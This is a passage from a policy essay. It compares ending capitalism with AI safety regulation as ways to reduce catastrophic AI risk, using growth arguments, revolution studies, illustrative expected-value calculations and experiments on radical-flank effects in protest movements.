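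Venkatesh does not defend a particular design, but argues that some noncapitalist system would probably protect the future better. He points to public schools and Wikipedia as public goods that nobody supplies for profit. A system that was better at providing public goods should also be better at preventing extinction. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly call good institutions all-purpose goods, because they help with pandemics, climate change and most other large problems.

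These examples mostly support weak anticapitalism, because they all exist in capitalist countries. Wikipedia is also a worrying model for AI, because volunteers who built a powerful AI system and gave it away could never take it back.

Venkatesh's argument about altruism is better. In a market, an executive who puts future generations first may lose the job, whereas a voter who does so risks very little. Suppose a measure would cost everyone $1,000 and make AI safer for people who haven't been born yet. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, voting for the measure costs the voter a hundredth of a cent on average. An economy that settled more questions by vote would therefore give more influence to people's consciences, but also to their carelessness, since a voter who gets the facts wrong loses just as little. And people in capitalist democracies can already vote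 on AI, even if the owners of capital have more say than they should.

Venkatesh has doubts about this part of the case because elected politicians may neglect future people much as managers do, and a new system could have flaws of its own. Replacing capitalism may also be so difficult that people who care about the far future should work on smaller reforms instead.

### Whether growth makes up for the danger

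The economist Tyler Cowen thinks concern for the distant future is a reason to favour capitalism, because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is seven times as large after a century, while one growing by 1 percent is less than three times as large. If economies grow faster under capitalism, the benefits of that growth may outweigh the harm from capitalism's neglect of the future.

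Venkatesh replies that science, fossil fuels and the potato may deserve some of the credit for modern growth, and that the system that grew fastest in the past may not do so in future. Growth also can't compound forever. If world output grew 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times today's total for every atom in the galaxy. And growth has brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction as well as medicine.

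Some of these replies are weak. A limit thousands of years away is no reason to give up growth this century, and the contrast between North and South Korea suggests that capitalism deserves much of the credit. But the point about weapons is serious. Cowen wants to maximise sustainable growth, and a catastrophe could end growth altogether, so his argument works only if capitalism doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely.

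The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growth could make people safer. Humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but get people through this period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). To illustrate the effect of time with invented numbers, suppose existing technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year until somebody invents a remedy. If the remedy takes 50 years, the total risk is 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the remedy takes 25 years and the total risk is 22 percent. But if the faster progress also doubles the yearly risk, the total is 40 percent.

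In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping growth in general, which some post-growth economists want, but a poor one for an AI race. The 2024 version is about speeding up every sector at once, with exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration adds to the danger directly. AI seems to fit both exceptions. In Gan's model, companies that hurry run a much higher risk, and on Jones's figures, rich countries should already be spending far more on safety than they do.

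The argument also gives revolutionaries a reason for caution. If wealth makes people willing to pay for safety, a change of system that made them poorer for a decade could make them less willing.

### Routes out of capitalism

In *Elements of a theory of transformation* (2009), Wright describes several ways to leave capitalism. In a rupture, a movement defeats the owners, destroys the old institutions and quickly builds new ones. People can also build alternatives, such as cooperatives, in the gaps of the existing economy and hope that they spread. Or reformers can work from within, through changes that give ordinary people more power while solving a problem for the elites. Wright's example is the right to vote, which at first looked like a threat to capitalism but made it more stable.

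Wright thinks a serious movement would have to combine these approaches, although they often interfere with each other. Wetzel notes in *Erik Olin Wright on the Transition to Socialism* that combining elections with alternative institutions makes sense for market socialists.

Building alternatives in the gaps of capitalism would do little about AI, because a cooperative running a modest chatbot would not change what the frontier developers do. Reform from within suits AI much better, because companies that fear each other would gain from a rule that slowed them all, and the public would gain control over them. But supporters of targeted regulation want the same rule, and it might help capitalism to last by solving one of its worst problems.

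Reform from within can also be very slow. In 1976 Sweden's main trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Each year, large companies would put 20 percent of their profits, as new shares, into funds that workers' organisations controlled. A company that earned 10 percent on its value would create new shares worth 2 percent of that value every year, so its private owners would have kept their majority for 35 years (1/1.02³⁵ is about a half). Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished it in the early 1990s.

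### The valley between two systems

A rupture would be quicker, but it would probably make people poorer first. Przeworski described a valley of falling living standards that a country must cross to reach socialism. In *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), Wright explains this "transition trough" on the generous assumptions that a socialist party wins a large majority and meets no armed resistance. Owners start moving their money before the party takes office. Just before Italy's 1976 elections, one industrialist said that "our money is already in Switzerland". Then supply chains, credit and prices stop working as they used to, and nobody has experience running their replacements.

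Suppose incomes would have grown by 1 percent a year under capitalism, but under socialism they fall by 20 percent at once and then grow by 3 percent a year. These numbers are invented and chosen to favor socialism. Incomes would catch up with the old path about 11 years after the switch, and people would have made up all their lost income after about 21 years. The US would hold at least two presidential elections before incomes caught up.

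During the transition, voters can't tell whether a fall in living standards is temporary or permanent. Wright expects the middle class to leave the coalition first, because an egalitarian government would ask it to give up more. The government would then lose the next election or hold on to power by undemocratic means. Something similar but milder happened in France. François Mitterrand's government nationalised most of the banks and several large industrial groups in 1982. Investors moved money abroad, the franc fell, and by March 1983 the government had switched to austerity.

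The best evidence on how long it takes to replace an economic system comes from countries that moved from central planning to markets. After communist rule ended in Poland in 1989, output fell by about a sixth and returned to its old level only around 1996. Russia's output fell by about 40 percent and took until roughly 2007 to recover. Both countries had working market economies to copy, while democratic planners would have no working model. China moved towards markets step by step from 1978 and grew fast throughout, so a country can avoid such a fall in output, but China's reforms took decades.

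### What revolutions achieve and what they risk

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to topple a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Fifty-three percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average, and violent ones about nine. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s.

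Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success when it reached its political goal, such as toppling a government, so their 53 percent success rate does not measure the chance of replacing capitalism. Most of the campaigns opposed dictators or foreign occupiers. A campaign against private ownership in a rich democracy would face a government that many people had voted for, so its chances are probably much lower.

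AI could lower them further, because nonviolent campaigns often win when soldiers and officials change sides, and AI systems that had replaced those people might not do so.

A successful revolution might also lead to war. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, argues that cautious people rarely lead successful revolutions. The winners have learned to settle disputes by force, and they have usually removed the institutions that could restrain them. In Colgan's data for 1945 to 2001, revolutionary governments in oil-exporting states were more than three times as likely as other states to start a militarised dispute. This figure doesn't cover revolutionary governments without oil. Colgan attributes the higher rate partly to the independence that oil money gives leaders. A revolutionary government could also get that independence from owning the AI industry.

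Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict when they end in a dictatorship built around one person. A socialist party that won an election and kept the courts and the press free would avoid much of this danger. Some might remain, since the upheaval may have effects separate from those of the new leader, as Colgan and Lucas (2017) argue in *Revolutionary Pathways*. Other governments no longer know what to expect. If the country had nuclear weapons and frontier AI, those governments would have good reason to hurry their own AI projects.

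Foreign developers would keep racing even if the United States abolished private ownership and halted its AI projects, and Chinese developers, who have trailed by about seven months, would soon be ahead. Some American researchers and investors would move to countries where they could carry on, and many would leave before the new government took office. That government would need the same treaty and inspections as a capitalist one. It might want them more, since no AI company would be lobbying against them, but China would have no obvious reason to trust it more.

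### The time available

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has reasons to sound ambitious. Other people expect a longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

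These dates are for different milestones. AI doesn't need to be able to run a law firm to do AI research, so it could start to speed up its own development long before it could do every office job. The danger could therefore come well before 2047 even if the panel is right.

| Event | Time it takes, or time from December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | 15 months |
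| Average nonviolent campaign against a government or occupier | About 3 years |
| Recovery of Poland's output after 1989 | About 7 years |
| Incomes catch up in the invented example | About 11 years |
| Median forecasts for AI that beats most professionals | About 20 to 24 years |
| New social relations at work, according to Przeworski | At least a generation |
| Private owners lose their majority under Meidner's plan | 35 years |

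If OpenAI meets its target, no known route could replace capitalism in time. If the panel's medians are right, a rupture could, but only if it started soon and met few setbacks.

Barrett and Schmidt distinguish urgent reforms from patient ones, and targeted reforms from broad ones. They think urgency makes more sense if people now have unusual influence over the long-term future. Replacing capitalism is a broad reform and, on most routes, a patient one. People who expect dangerous AI in the 2040s could reasonably work on it alongside safety laws, but for those who expect dangerous AI in 2028, the change would come too late.

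### If AI causes the crisis

Socialists can reply that a political system may look permanent for decades and then fall in a few months. In his seminar notes, *Sociology 929 Interrogations #8. Ruptural Transformation*, Wright argues that the Russian and Chinese revolutions would not have happened without the world wars. People who expect ruin under the old system have much less to lose by replacing it. Wright adds that neither revolution set up democratic controls on its leaders.

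AI could produce a crisis of this kind by putting most people out of work. If incomes under capitalism in the invented example fell by 3 percent a year instead of growing by 1 percent, incomes under socialism would overtake them in less than four years instead of 11. In *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), Wright accepts that mass unemployment from new technology would change the analysis, but calls a permanent decline speculative without a convincing theory of what would cause it. AI is now a plausible cause, so this reply is stronger than when Wright rejected it.

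But people who want a new system because they have lost their jobs can't strike for it. They could still vote, but they would have lost one of their main ways to bring it about. An AI catastrophe could also happen before mass unemployment, for example if a terrorist used AI to make a virus.

Crises can speed up milder measures too. About two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government stopped civilian car production. The factories made tanks and aircraft engines until 1945, while the car companies stayed in private hands. If an AI accident frightened the public that much, the government could probably stop companies from training new models within weeks, long before anyone had agreed on a replacement for capitalism.

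## Calculating which remedy removes more risk

An emergency halt to AI training might remove less of the danger than a new economic system would, but it is far more likely to happen. As in the airline example, one can multiply how much each remedy would achieve by how likely it is, but one should also subtract any new danger it brings:

R = p × f − d

Here p is the chance that a remedy takes effect in time, f is the share of the risk of an AI catastrophe that it would then remove, and d is the risk it adds on average. The result, R, is the share of the risk that the remedy would remove on average.

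Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose strict regulation has a 40 percent chance of passing in time and would remove 30 percent of the risk. On average, it removes 12 percent of the risk (0.4 × 0.3). Suppose ending capitalism has a 1 percent chance of happening in time and would remove 60 percent of the risk, with most of the remaining risk coming from rivalry between states. On average, it removes 0.6 percent of the risk (0.01 × 0.6). If the chance of a catastrophe starts at 10 percent, regulation lowers it to 8.8 percent on average, and ending capitalism lowers it to 9.94 percent.

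To match regulation's expected 12 percent reduction in risk, ending capitalism would need a 20 percent chance of happening in time if it removed 60 percent of the risk, and a 12 percent chance even if it removed all of it.

These figures leave out d, which could matter a lot for a revolution because it includes the effects of failed attempts. Suppose the 1 percent chance of success comes with a 9 percent chance of a failed revolution that makes a catastrophe a tenth more likely. Failure would then add 0.9 percent to the risk on average, more than the 0.6 percent that success would remove. Regulation can also add danger, for instance by driving AI research to a country with weaker rules. But it would have to add 11.4 percent to the risk to do only as well as a revolution that added none.

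The 30 percent is a guess, though it lies between the modest effect of workplace inspections and the much larger improvement in airline safety. It also depends on the law. A disclosure law that had a 90 percent chance of passing and would remove 2 percent of the risk would reduce the risk by 1.8 percent on average. A law requiring a licence to train AI models would reduce it by 12.5 percent on average if it had a 25 percent chance of passing and would remove half of the risk. The law that is easiest to pass may therefore be a poor choice.

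### What would reverse the result

| Assumptions | Regulation removes | Ending capitalism removes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 12% | 0.6% |
| Companies weaken regulation until its effect is 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| The danger is fifty years away, and ending capitalism has a 25% chance | 12% | 15% |
| The same, but regulation's chance also rises to 60% | 18% | 15% |

If AI companies capture the regulators, ending capitalism can remove more risk than regulation does. But the companies would have to reduce regulation's effect to less than 1.5 percent, a twentieth of the starting figure. If they only halved it, regulation would still remove ten times as much risk as ending capitalism. Capture is therefore quite a strong objection to a law like California's SB 53, which can't stop a model, but a much weaker one to a law that could.

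In this case, ending capitalism removes 0.6 percent of the risk and regulation removes 0.4 percent, so more than 99 percent remains either way. Someone who believes that regulation is hopeless and that dangerous AI is close should expect both remedies to fail.

If the danger is fifty years away, the case for ending capitalism improves more than the case for regulation, because a movement would have time to grow. With a 25 percent chance of success, ending capitalism would remove 15 percent of the risk. But legislators would also have more time, and regulation would again remove as much risk if its own chance of success rose to 50 percent.

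### What extra effort adds

These totals can mislead someone who is deciding what to campaign for. One person's work will only slightly change the chance of either remedy, so a campaigner should compare what the same effort would add to each:

gain = (increase in p) × f

If a year's work would add the same number of percentage points to the chance of either remedy, spending it on ending capitalism would reduce the expected risk twice as much, because ending capitalism removes twice as much risk as regulation. This would be true even if the chance of ending capitalism started at 1 percent and the chance of regulation at 40. A campaigner could therefore agree that regulation is much more likely and still sensibly work on ending capitalism.

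But the same effort probably won't add the same number of percentage points to each remedy's chance, since very unlikely outcomes tend to be hard to make more likely. Suppose instead that a campaign raises the odds of whichever remedy it supports by a tenth. Regulation's chance rises from 40 to 42.3 percent, which removes another 0.7 percent of the risk. The chance of ending capitalism rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, which removes another 0.06 percent. The campaign then removes about twelve times as much risk if it supports regulation.

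Venkatesh argues that people are more likely to develop a better system if more of them embrace anticapitalism and think about the problem. This is reasonable, since an extra person often achieves more where few people are working. But socialists have been trying to replace capitalism for more than a century, with mass parties and millions of members, while serious work on AI safety laws is only a few years old, so an extra expert on AI law probably adds more than an extra socialist. Money may be different, because another $10,000 of advertising is tiny compared with what AI super PACs spend.

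### Reform or revolution

People can also work on both remedies, so it matters whether one helps or hinders the other. Socialists have argued about this since the 1890s. Eduard Bernstein, a leading German Social Democrat, saw that capitalism wasn't collapsing as many Marxists had expected, and concluded that workers could reach socialism gradually, through elections, unions and cooperatives. Rosa Luxemburg replied in *Social Reform or Revolution?* (1899) that people who choose reform instead of taking power will end up with an improved capitalism rather than reaching socialism more slowly. She still wanted socialists to fight for reforms, because the fight taught workers to organise.

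Luxemburg was right that reform would not lead to socialism. Social democratic parties won shorter working days, pensions and public health care, and their countries stayed capitalist. But this matters much less to someone whose only goal is to prevent an AI catastrophe. A safety law that prevents one achieves that goal, whether or not it brings socialism any closer.

Luxemburg's other argument is more of a problem for regulation. She compared the work of unions to the labor of Sisyphus, because the economy keeps undoing what they win. If each new US Congress had a 5 percent chance of repealing an AI safety law, the law would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 28 percent chance of lasting 50. People who expect the danger to come late should therefore care as much about keeping a law as about passing it. A new economic system may not last either, as happened in Eastern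 Europe, where communist governments fell in 1989.

The philosopher Karl Popper defended gradual reform for a different reason in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that nobody knows enough to predict the results of rebuilding a whole society. If a government changes one institution, people can compare the result with what they expected and correct the mistake, but if it changes everything at once, they can't tell which change did the damage. The planners also have a reason to silence complaints, since every large change upsets somebody and they need many years to finish. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly recommends adapting liberal institutions to the challenges of the far future instead of building radical new ones.

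Popper's argument is about mistakes in policy, most of which can be corrected, though nobody could learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. If a safety law is too strict, the country loses some useful technology, and the legislature can relax the law. If the law is too weak, a catastrophe may happen before anyone can strengthen it. Popper's reasoning therefore supports reversible reforms, but it gives no reason to make them weak.

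The French philosopher André Gorz looked for a position between Bernstein's and Luxemburg's. In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), he distinguished reforms that fit the needs of the existing system from "non-reformist reforms", which are based on what people need and shift power towards them. For example, a pay rise leaves the employer in charge, while a right for workers to help decide how a factory operates makes their next demand easier to win.

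Gorz's test is useful even for people who don't want socialism. Suppose a law puts government evaluators inside AI companies and by itself removes 5 percent of the risk. Suppose also that the evaluators' findings raise the chance of strict licensing from 40 to 60 percent. If licensing removes 30 percent of the risk, that 20-point increase removes another 6 percent on average, more than the law's direct effect. Sanders's AI dividend could make later safety laws less likely by giving voters a reason to resist them.

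Some critics fear that safety laws will crowd out larger changes. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that standards and reporting requirements can leave surveillance and the decline of workers' power untouched. It cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" made lawful violence seem legitimate and limited structural change. An AI company could similarly answer complaints about its power by pointing to its safety certificate.

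Some evidence suggests that moderate proposals draw support away from radical ones. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose safety standards instead. Only 6 percent wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. Banning local data centres is a much smaller demand than ending capitalism.

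Modest demands can fail too. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes people in AI safety who dismissed a pause as politically impossible and preferred small nudges. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, even though it was a fairly light bill. One veto doesn't show that a pause would have done better.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Radical campaigners, whom sociologists call a movement's radical flank, could help regulation by making it look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this idea in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants first read about an activist group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied at random. Then they all read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

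In the animal rights experiment, which had 1,116 participants, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, with some members advocating violence. The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the radical tactics in it were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

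| Support for the moderate group | After peaceful tactics by the first group | After radical tactics by the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (scale up to 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (scale up to 100) | 69.31 | 73.15 |

Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme, and participants identified with it more. The effect was small in both experiments, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment.

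Radical goals did not have the same effect. Support for the moderate climate group did not differ significantly depending on whether the first group wanted to end fossil fuels within a year or phase them out over 15 years. This is a problem for anticapitalists who hope their demands will make AI regulation look moderate, because most of them are radical in their goals rather than their tactics.

The experiments may also exaggerate the benefit. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in the news. A movement's opponents also usually try to convince people that the groups are really the same, and nobody did that in the experiments.

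Other studies give mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports an experiment with 485 people about a British university's catering and another with 455 people about fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes six earlier experiments, also by Willer and Feinberg with a colleague, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement.

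Research on climate protest is somewhat more encouraging. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made people like the protesters less but increased their concern about climate change and their intention to act. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a larger British trial, which compared 2,573 people who read about disruptive protests with 649 who didn't. The trial used 100 real news articles, chosen at random with more weight on widely read ones. The results suggest that the coverage mostly helped environmental attitudes.

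### Protest against AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether radical AI protest raises support for moderate AI groups. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, the research group Social Change Lab says there is virtually no empirical research on mobilising people around AI governance. The group has since run a randomised trial of messages with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of how much each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The trial compared reasons for worrying about AI, not kinds of protest, but it suggests that a campaign about jobs or power bills, which anticapitalists are well placed to run, could attract more people than one about extinction. It doesn't show whether those people would then support rules against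 a catastrophe.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and so letting more moderate groups win policy changes. The article also reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist. Stop AI, which the activist reportedly belonged to, and the campaign group PauseAI both condemned violence.

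An incident like that could hurt every AI safety group. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public clearly distinguishes the two, but doubts that this will happen in AI safety. Protest groups and policy organisations may share funders, and few people know the field well enough to tell them apart. This is a good reason for moderate groups to keep their distance from protest groups, but it doesn't show that protest itself does harm.

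Some protesters are already going further than marches. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December 2026. A hunger strike endangers only the striker, so we can learn little about how the public will react to it from experiments on protests with stone-throwing and property damage.

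Linking AI safety with socialism could do more harm than linking it with protest, at least in the United States. In Verasight's survey, fewer Republicans supported public ownership of AI companies when the question named Sanders. Suppose a campaign to end capitalism made AI safety look like a socialist cause and so lowered the chance of regulation from 40 to 38 percent. On the starting figures, that would offset the entire 0.6 percent of the risk that ending capitalism could be expected to remove.
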